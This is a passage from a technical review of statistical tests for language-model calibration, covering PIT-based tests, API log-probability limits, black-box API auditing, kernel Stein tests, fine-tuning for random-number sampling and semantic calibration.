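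The same thing must happen in the study's top-k row. When the model is nearly certain of a token, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 keeps only that token, while top-k sampling also keeps four others. An analyst should therefore count impossible tokens before computing PIT values.

### Averaging over contexts

Pooling loses information for a more general reason, which a theorem in the same paper makes precise. It covers text from a Markov chain, in which the next token depends only on the last m tokens. For each context c, compare the true distribution of the next token with the model's. In the long run,

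average over c of D(true given c ‖ model given c) ≥ D(pooled PIT values ‖ uniform).

The proof starts with a single context, where the divergence of the PIT values from uniformity equals the divergence between the two token distributions, because the transform preserves it. Pooling then averages the PIT distributions of all the contexts. Since the divergence is convex, the pooled PIT values' divergence from uniformity is at most the average of the divergences in the individual contexts. The two are equal if the PIT values have the same distribution in every context. If the errors point in different directions, the pooled divergence can be much smaller than the average, or even zero.

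A chain with two tokens, A and B, shows how much the pooled value can miss. The chain repeats its last token with probability 0.8, but the model gives both tokens a probability of 0.5 every time. With A listed first, A has the lower half of the PIT scale and B the upper half. After an A, the histogram has height 1.6 in the lower half and 0.4 in the upper half. After a B, the heights are the other way round. Both tokens are equally common in the long run, so the pooled histogram is exactly flat and its divergence is zero. In each context, however, the divergence is

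0.8 · log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 · log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats,

where a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms.

The error makes neighbouring PIT values dependent. Each value's position within its half of the unit interval is random, but consecutive values tend to fall in the same half. The two halves have means of 0.25 and 0.75, and the correlation between one half and the next is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This gives a covariance of 0.6/16, and dividing by the variance of a uniform variable, 1/12, gives a correlation of 0.45. With about 19 tokens, a correlation test at the 5 per cent level rejects half the time.

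The maximum-of-t test also works, but it needs more tokens. With t = 2, both values are below 0.5 in 40 per cent of pairs, compared with 25 per cent under the model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov threshold falls to 0.15, the size of this gap, at about 82 pairs, or 164 tokens.

A better component order would make the pooled test work too. The analyst can always list the most recent token first, which is valid because this order depends only on the past. Repeats then always fall in the lower half, the pooled histogram has heights of 1.6 and 0.4, and its divergence is the full 0.19 nats. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs only about 21 tokens to detect the error. The PIT values are also independent in this order, because whether the chain repeats itself at one step does not affect whether it does so at the next. The error therefore shows up entirely as non-uniformity, whereas in the original order it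 showed up entirely as dependence.

In real text, nobody knows in advance which order will line up the errors, so a small pooled divergence does not prove that the model is close to the truth. The theorem guarantees only that the model's average distance from the truth is at least as large as the pooled divergence. Pooled values therefore cannot rank texts by their distance from the model, which may be why random tokens scored lower than articles.

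Compression, which Rammal and colleagues considered and rejected, has a related problem. The average number of nats needed to encode each token with a model is the entropy of the text plus the divergence, and nobody knows the entropy of human writing. Comparing the model with a rival avoids this problem, because the unknown entropy is the same for both and cancels. If the rival's log-probability for the text is higher by a long-run average of 0.05 nats per token, the tested model's average divergence is at least 0.05. This is again only a lower bound, but it requires no token order and does not cancel across contexts as the pooled PIT does.

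### A procedure for testing text

The problems in the LLaMA-2 study suggest a sounder way to run the test. The analyst should settle the first three steps before looking at the text.

1. **Fix the sampling rule.** The temperature, any cut-off and the length of the context are all part of the reference law. For human text, a temperature of 1 without cut-offs is the natural choice, because a cut-off gives zero probability to tokens that people use.
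2. **Condition on the prompt.** The model did not write the prompt, so the analyst gives it to the model but computes PIT values only for the response.
3. **Choose the token order.** Listing tokens from most to least probable at each position exposes temperature errors. The analyst should also fix the seed if the PIT values are random.
4. **Test uniformity and dependence.** The text should be newer than the model's training data, and the significance level needs a correction for the number of tests.
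5. **Report the size of the departure.** A p-value alone says little about a long text.

Rammal and colleagues tried leaving out the prompt and found that the value of a response soon became low anyway. This makes sense because the response itself reveals much of what the prompt said. If a prompt asks for an answer in French, a model without the prompt gives French a low probability at the first word but not at the twentieth. Leaving out the prompt is still an error in a calibration test, because the distribution of a response without its prompt is a different reference law. A correct model can therefore fail, especially on short responses. But including the prompt does not test how the model's errors vary with it, for the same reason that a model can pass without using an external input.

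For step 4, the analyst can extend the earlier test of interval midpoints. Let mₜ again be the midpoint at position t and vₜ its variance under the model, and let hₜ be any number computed from the prompt and the earlier tokens. Then

Z = Σₜ hₜ(mₜ − ½) / √(Σₜ hₜ²vₜ)

is approximately standard normal in a long text if the model is right, provided no few terms dominate the sums. Each term has mean zero given the past, whatever h is.

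The choice of h determines what the test can detect. Setting hₜ = 1 gives the earlier test of the average midpoint. Setting hₜ = mₜ₋₁ − ½ tests for dependence between neighbours, and rejects the model of the two-token chain half the time after 11 tokens, compared with 19 for the randomized values. If hₜ is 1 after an opening quotation mark and 0 elsewhere, the test checks whether the model is calibrated at the start of quotations. Such tests avoid averaging over all contexts, but only for features that the analyst thinks of. A regression of the PIT values on the context, like the one Zhao and colleagues use for images, can cover a wider range of features.

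Step 5 matters because no language model is exactly right about human text, so the test will reject any of them given a large enough sample. If the divergence is D nats per token, a test aimed at the right error has about an even chance of rejecting at the 5 per cent level with 1.92/D tokens. A divergence of 0.001 therefore takes about 1,900 tokens to detect, and one of 0.00001 takes about 190,000. Both divergences are far smaller than the 0.19 nats of the two-token chain. The report should therefore give the estimated divergence, minus the (k − 1)/(2n) expected by chance, with a margin of error found by resampling whole documents, because resampling single tokens would ignore the dependence between tokens in the same document.

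### Interfaces that return only a few probabilities

The procedure needs the model's probability for every token, which is easy to get for a model with public weights, such as LLaMA-2, but not for most commercial models. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that only 23 per cent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log probabilities, and these endpoints give between 5 and 20 per token.

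A short list is still enough for a valid test. The analyst treats all the unlisted tokens as a single outcome, "other", and gives it the remaining probability. For example, if the interface returns five tokens with a total probability of 0.97 and the observed token is not among them, its PIT value is a random point between 0.97 and 1. The values are still independent and uniform under a correct model, because the argument for the randomized PIT also holds for merged outcomes. However, the test cannot detect errors in how the model divides the remaining 3 per cent.

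To score a text that the model did not write, the analyst has to send the text before each token, request one more token, and compare the returned probabilities with the actual next token. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 requests. The returned log probabilities usually refer to a temperature of 1, so the analyst has to rescale them to test another temperature. If only a short list of token probabilities is returned, the rescaling is approximate, because the total depends on how the missing probability is spread over the unlisted tokens.

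The returned log probabilities also vary between identical requests. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" repeatedly for two weeks and got slightly different values each time, because the values depend on the hardware and on the other requests processed at the same time. This should not matter for text that the model generates itself, as long as each token's probabilities come from the request that generated it. For other text, the analyst should save the first set of probabilities rather than repeat requests until the test result looks better.

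Chauvin and colleagues use these fluctuating numbers to test whether an endpoint still serves the same model. Their test compares the average log probabilities from two sets of requests and can detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The test doesn't measure calibration, but an analyst can use it to check whether the model changed during a study.

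Some newer models return no log probabilities. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why they had disappeared, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, and was told that this is intended for the Gemini 3 models. A thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message stating that log probabilities are not supported with reasoning models, although one participant still got some from GPT-5.1.

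### Ranking whole replies

An analyst without access to a model's probabilities can still compare samples. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) examines which model an interface is serving by comparing two sets of replies. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same question with a randomized PIT. It considers a user who pays for a model with public weights and suspects that the provider is running something cheaper.

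For each of 100 prompts from real conversations, they take one reply from the provider and 100 replies from their own copy of the model. They score each reply by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks, where their copy ranks the vocabulary from most to least probable. They find the position of the provider's score among the 100 reference scores for the same prompt, breaking ties at random. If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, these positions are close to uniformly distributed. Replies to different prompts are independent, so a test of uniformity needs no correction for dependence.

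Zhu and colleagues varied the share of replies from an altered model between 0 and 100 per cent and averaged the rejection rate over that range. A test with the right size but no power would average about 0.05. The table compares their test with two others. The string comparison measures how often replies have the same characters in the same places. The pooled test uses the same scores as theirs but combines those from all prompts before comparing them.

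| Alteration | Rank within each prompt | String comparison | Pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, weights stored in 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama, 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral, 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma, 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Gemma with a hidden "Dan" jailbreak prompt | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.867 |

Some prompts have more predictable answers than others, and this variation can hide a small change in the model when a test pools the scores. Ranking each reply against others to the same prompt removes this variation, which is the main advantage of the PIT here. The rank test and the pooled test also use different statistics, which may explain part of the difference in their results. The rank test uses the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which averages the squared gaps between two distribution functions, while the pooled test uses the largest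 gap, as in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

Zhu and colleagues also changed the temperature and the top-p cut-off. Their test was generally better than the other two at detecting these changes. They consider this sensitivity an advantage because a user who asks for one setting should not get another. Unlike the numbering in the LLaMA-2 study, their score depends directly on each token's probability.

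The score discards information, because different replies can have the same average. If the four-token probabilities apply at two successive positions, the replies "A C" and "C A" get the same score, so the test cannot detect a model that produces one too often and the other too rarely. The test also requires a trusted copy of the model.

### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, and this changes what the probabilities mean. Let r be the reasoning and a the answer to a question x. The probability of the answer is

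p(a | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) · p(a | x, r),

a sum over every line of reasoning the model might have followed. The token probabilities from a single run give only p(a | x, r) for the reasoning in that run.

Suppose a model concludes "yes" in half its runs and "no" in the other half, and each time gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. Over all runs, "yes" has a probability of 0.5. If the correct answer to such questions is "yes" half the time, the model's answers are calibrated. But an analyst who uses the probabilities from one run per question will find that half the correct answers had a probability of 0.01, and will reject the model.

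The remedy is to ask each question many times and use the answers as a sample. Put the possible answers in a fixed order. If L of M sampled answers come before the correct one and E are the same, the PIT value is

u = (L + v · (E + 1)) / (M + 1),

with v drawn as before. If the correct answer behaves like one more draw from the model, u is exactly uniform for any M, since all M + 1 answers are then interchangeable. (Zhu and colleagues use (L + vE)/M, which is almost the same for M = 100.) A small sample therefore does not cause false rejections, but it gives a coarser comparison and less power.

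### The kernel Stein test for sequences

Baum, Kanagawa and Gretton (2023), in *A Kernel Stein Test of Goodness of Fit for Sequential Models*, test sequence models without a token order or next-token probabilities. Their method needs only the ratio of the model's probabilities for two similar sequences. For a sequence x, they consider its neighbours y, which differ from it by one inserted, deleted or replaced token. For any function f of a sequence, they compute

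(Af)(x) = Σ_y g(p(y)/p(x)) · (f(y) − f(x)), with g(t) = t/(1 + t).

If x comes from the model, the average of (Af)(x) is zero. This is because p(x) · g(p(y)/p(x)) equals p(x)p(y)/(p(x) + p(y)), which doesn't change if we swap x and y. So in the average over all sequences, the term for moving from x to y cancels the term for moving back.

The two-token chain shows how this detects an error. Sequences have length two, and only replacements are allowed. The model gives AA, AB, BA and BB equal probability, so g is always ½. Let f be 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. Both neighbours of AA have different tokens, so (Af)(AA) = ½ · (−1) + ½ · (−1) = −1, and the same holds for BB. For AB and BA, Af is 1. The average of Af is zero under the model. In the true chain, the two tokens match in 80 per cent of sequences, so the average is −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6.

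The test uses a kernel, a measure of similarity between sequences, to find the largest average over a whole class of functions, so an analyst does not have to guess f. Baum and colleagues mostly use a kernel that counts the short strings two sequences have in common. They get the critical value by simulating from the model or, if that is too hard, by reweighting the observed sequences at random.

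The Stein test is most useful when next-token probabilities are impractical to compute. In one experiment, GPT-2 completed the prompt "How are" with at most five more tokens, and Baum and colleagues kept only completions that ended in a question mark. The Rosenblatt transform would need the probability of each token given that the completion will end in a question mark, which means summing over the possible continuations. The Stein test avoids this sum because the unknown total cancels in the ratio p(y)/p(x). With 50 questions, it was better than a comparison of samples at detecting that some of them came from the prompt "Where is" instead.

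The Stein test needs many independent sequences, while the PIT can use one long text. The Stein test also has to evaluate the model on every neighbour of each sequence, so when Baum and colleagues tested GPT-2, they allowed changes only near the end of the sequence and only to 16 likely tokens. Under this restriction, some sequences cannot be reached from others, and the test may miss errors in how the model divides probability between them.

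When token probabilities are available, they can be far more informative. In one simulation, the model is a walk around a circle of eight symbols that pauses with a probability of only about 1 in 8,000 at each step, while the real walk pauses a fifth of the time. With 30 sequences, the Stein test always rejected the model, and a comparison of samples rejected it 62 per cent of the time. A test based on token probabilities would need only one or two pauses to reject it.

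Sequence length is the Stein test's clearest weakness. Baum and colleagues simulated sequences with an average length of 20 and tested them against a model that implied an average of 8. With 30 sequences, the test rejected the model only 3.5 per cent of the time. They recommend testing the lengths separately. A PIT test can include length by treating the end of the text as another token. In this example, the 30 sequences have about 600 steps in total, and the model gives the end token a probability of 1/8 at each step, so there should be about 75 endings. There are only 30, more than five standard errors too few.

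## Random numbers and answers from language models: narrower tests

Nobody knows the true distribution of human text, so failing a test on real text doesn't reveal what a model's probabilities should have been. Two narrower tasks reduce this problem. When a user asks for a random draw from a named distribution, the request specifies the right probabilities. For a factual question, an analyst can group the many possible replies into a few answers and check the probabilities of those answers.

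Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, studied the first task. Their prompts ask for exactly one random number from a distribution with stated parameters, such as a Poisson distribution with mean 4. They fine-tuned 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters on 24 families of distributions, and kept another 12 families for testing. (The first version of the study, which Chandar Research Lab's *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* summarises, had 30 families and held out 6.)

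### Next-token targets on a tree of prefixes

A language model writes a number as a sequence of tokens, so training needs a target for each next token. Baldelli and colleagues list the valid outputs with their probabilities and arrange them in a tree, where outputs that begin with the same tokens share a branch. At each prefix, the target is

q(token | prefix) = P(output begins with prefix and then token) / P(output begins with prefix).

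For example, suppose a user asks the model for a whole number from 1 to 12, with each number equally likely, and each digit is one token. Four of the outputs (1, 10, 11 and 12) begin with a 1, so the first token should be 1 with probability 1/3 and each other digit from 2 to 9 with probability 1/12. After a 1, the model should stop or write 0, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4. The probability of 11 is then 1/3 · 1/4 = 1/12, as it should be.

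Their soft-target method draws an output from the target distribution q and trains the model to match q at every prefix of that output. The hard-target method doesn't use the tree and trains on the drawn numbers as ordinary text. Each drawn number contains less information than the full target, so they used 1,988 training steps for the hard method and 189 for the soft one. When they gave four models about 2,000 steps of soft training, the two methods sampled about equally well.

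### Before and after fine-tuning

For each test prompt, Baldelli and colleagues took 1,000 draws in separate requests. They measured the average distance between the sorted draws and the matching quantiles of the target, divided by the gap between the target's 5 and 95 per cent quantiles. They also computed the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between q and the model's next-token probabilities. The table gives results for five models on the held-out families. The "after" columns list the soft method first and the hard method second.

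| Model | Distance before | Distance after | Divergence before | Divergence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.31 | 0.24, 0.21 | 2.7 | 0.7, 0.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.25 | 0.10, 0.12 | 3.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.24 | 0.10, 0.12 | 10.3 | 0.3, 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.17 | 0.20, 0.19 | 2.5 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.15, 0.11 | 1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

This is a large improvement, but the models are still far from calibrated. With a normal target, 1,000 perfect draws would give a distance of about 0.01. Shifting the whole distribution by a third of a standard deviation would give a distance of 0.1, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs only about 110 draws to detect such a shift.

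The "before" distances for Llama and GPT-OSS partly reflect a few absurd outputs. When asked for a Poisson number with mean 1, GPT-OSS-20B once gave around 10³¹. The PIT is less sensitive to such outliers because its values cannot exceed 1, so one bad draw in 1,000 moves the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic by at most 0.001.

The improvement from fine-tuning held when Baldelli and colleagues reworded the training prompts in three ways. In all 12 models, the worst divergence after fine-tuning was still lower than the best one before it. No sampling temperature gave the original models both as many valid numbers and as good a fit as fine-tuning did.

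### Transfer to ordinary language, and what it cost

Fine-tuning on numbers also changed how the models answered requests such as "Name a random city". Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B chose Wednesday 80 per cent of the time when asked for a random weekday. Afterwards its most common answer came up about 40 per cent of the time, which is still too often for an even draw. Over 102 such prompts, the share of distinct answers among 100 replies rose from 11 per cent to 49 per cent with the soft method and to 36 per cent with the hard one. This share rose in 8 of the 12 models and fell in the smallest Qwen model and both Llama models. There is no agreed target for cities, so these results show more variety but not necessarily better calibration.

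A request for multiple-choice questions has a clearer target, because the prompt asks for the correct answers to be spread evenly over A, B, C and D. With the soft method, GPT-OSS-20B's total variation distance from an even spread fell from 0.17 to 0.06. However, the share of replies in the required format also fell, from 100 to 21 per cent, and the distance was calculated only from replies in that format.

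The clearest loss was in arithmetic. On 100 school word problems, GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy fell from 62 per cent to 2 or 3 per cent, depending on the method, while Qwen3-14B's rose from 86 per cent to between 88 and 90. The average score over all models fell from 0.65 to about 0.54, and GPT-OSS-20B probably accounts for about half of the drop. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning makes models reason less. The models' fit to ordinary text mostly stayed the same or improved, so the training did not simply flatten all their probabilities.

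### Testing the draws token by token

The analyst applies the Rosenblatt transform here by using the target as the reference law and the model's draws as the data, which requires no access to the model's probabilities. Suppose the model writes 11 in the example with numbers from 1 to 12. With digits in numerical order, the first 1 has the interval from 0 to 1/3. The options for the second token, in order, are stop, 0, 1 and 2, so the second 1 has the interval from 0.5 to 0.75. A random point in each interval gives the two PIT values. The analyst can skip the final stop because it is certain and so contains no information.

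Testing each token position separately can reveal errors that are hard to see in the complete numbers. Suppose the target is uniform over 0.00, 0.01, …, 0.99, and a model draws the first decimal digit correctly but always writes 7 as the second. The distance measure is only 0.03, lower than any fine-tuned model achieved on the held-out families. Detecting the error with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the PIT values of the complete numbers takes about 380 draws. But the PIT value of the second digit always lies between 0.7 and 0.8, so the same test on that position takes only four draws. The divergence from q would also reveal this error, but computing it requires the model's probabilities.

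A model that writes 0.5 instead of 0.50 has given a valid number, so it makes sense to convert all outputs to one format first. The analyst should count invalid outputs separately, like the impossible tokens in the LLaMA-2 study.

### Repeated draws in one conversation

All these draws came from separate requests, so they are independent whatever the model's distribution is. In a single conversation, the model conditions each draw on the earlier ones. Even a model with the correct distribution for single draws can produce draws that depend on earlier ones to any degree. The fine-tuning prompts contained no earlier draws, so a model could not learn from them to ignore such draws.

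Suppose a model picks a day of the week uniformly at random, then keeps picking uniformly from the six days other than the one it just named. By symmetry, each draw is uniform over the seven days, so a test that pools draws from many conversations does not detect a problem. But the model never names the same day twice in a row. Independent draws would repeat one time in seven, so twenty consecutive pairs without a repeat are enough to reject independence at the 5 per cent level. A test of the correlation between neighbouring PIT values needs about 145 pairs, because that correlation is only −0.16.

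To test a conversation, the analyst uses the same target for every draw and applies the transform to all the draws in sequence. The PIT values should be uniform and independent within and between draws. Baldelli and colleagues cite earlier work in which models sampled worse when each draw was a separate request. One possible reason is that a model writing several numbers can choose later ones to offset earlier ones, which flattens the histogram but makes the draws dependent.

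### Semantic calibration

Factual questions rarely have a known distribution of replies, but they do have right answers. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sample 50 replies to each question and group those with the same meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The model's confidence c is the share of replies that give its most common answer. The model is semantically calibrated if, for every c,

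P(most common answer is right | confidence = c) = c.

Among questions where 70 per cent of the replies agree, for example, that answer should be right 70 per cent of the time.

Language models learn to predict tokens, so it is not obvious why they should be calibrated in this sense. Nakkiran and colleagues explain it through the training loss, which is the log score of the correct text. Suppose that on questions with confidence c the most common answer is right with probability a. Now multiply the probability of every reply in that group by eᵗ, and rescale all probabilities to add up to 1. The average loss changes by

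log(1 − c + c · eᵗ) − a · t.

The slope of this expression at t = 0 is c − a. If the model is overconfident (c > a), a slightly negative t lowers the loss. If c = a, no value of t lowers the loss, because the expression is convex and its minimum is at t = 0. A model is therefore semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss.

They then assume that pretraining finds any such improvement that is easy to learn. The gains can be small. For example, correcting a confidence of 70 per cent to the true 60 per cent saves only 0.023 nats per answer.

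Whether the adjustment is easy to learn depends on what the model can predict about its own reply. The model has to apply the adjustment one token at a time, by multiplying each next-token probability by

1 + (eᵗ − 1) · g

and rescaling, where g is the probability that a reply continuing with that token will end in the most common answer. The right t also depends on c, which the model has to estimate before it writes anything. This is plausible for the capital of France, but much less so for a maths problem that takes ten steps to solve.

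### Base models, instruction tuning and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations, using models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and maths questions. The results largely matched their predictions:

- Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence. Small models were about as well calibrated as large ones.
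- Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version trained on example answers stayed fairly well calibrated, but the version trained further on human preferences did not.
- Base models that reasoned step by step on maths problems were underconfident. On school problems the most common answer was almost always right, but many individual replies disagreed with it.

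They also tested the explanation more directly. For five base models and three styles of reply, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's distribution of answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. Most of the hard-to-predict cases involved step-by-step reasoning. This is only a correlation over 15 combinations of model and reply style, but it supports the part of the argument that they could not prove.

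The reasoning results come from prompting base and instruction-tuned models to work step by step. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) includes models trained to reason, but its token-level test measures confidence as the probability of the answer label after the reasoning. As in the earlier yes-or-no example, that probability depends on a single line of reasoning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead trains the distribution of sampled answers. It rewards correct replies for agreeing with other replies to the same question, and incorrect ones for disagreeing.

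### Calibrated answers from a wrong token distribution

Semantic calibration is far weaker than full conditional calibration because it first discards the wording of answers. Suppose people answer "Paris" 90 per cent of the time and "It's Paris" 10 per cent, and a model reverses these shares. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions is 1.76 nats, but it falls to zero once the answers are grouped by meaning. Merging outcomes can reduce a divergence but never increase it, so good calibration on grouped answers does not limit the error in the token probabilities.

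Semantic calibration also concerns only the most common answer. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on a set of questions, and they are right 70, 5 and 25 per cent of the time. The model is semantically calibrated on these questions. A randomized PIT with the answers in that order would reveal the error, because its histogram would have heights of 1, 0.25 and 2.5 instead of being flat.

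Errors on different questions with the same confidence can cancel, as errors on different inputs can in a pooled PIT. Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect their mechanism to produce full calibration even for the grouped answers, because that would require more adjustments than the model can learn.

### Next-token coverage

In earlier work on sets of likely next tokens, *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023) tested OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. For each token, they added up the probabilities of all tokens at least as likely as the one that occurred. They then found the threshold that this total stayed below for a target share of tokens, such as 90 per cent. The threshold was above the target at every level, so they concluded that the models were overconfident, and slightly more so as size increased.

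The total used by Ravfogel and colleagues is the ordinary PIT with tokens listed from most to least probable and no random draw, so even a correct model can have thresholds above the target. In the four-token example, a correct model's 90 per cent threshold is 0.95. The bias is largest when one token is nearly certain, which is also where they found the most overconfidence. It may also explain part of the trend with model size, if larger models are more often nearly certain. Their finding that top-p sets with p = 0.9 contained the correct token less than 90 per cent of the time is better evidence of overconfidence, because a correct model's sets would contain it at least that often.

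*Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a random draw in the score, which removes this bias. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors* (2024) found that top-p sampling achieved most of its coverage through sets of 60,000 to 80,000 tokens, which rule out very little. *CoVeR* (2025) extends coverage guarantees from single tokens to whole sequences. The standard guarantee for conformal prediction sets still holds only on average over all contexts.
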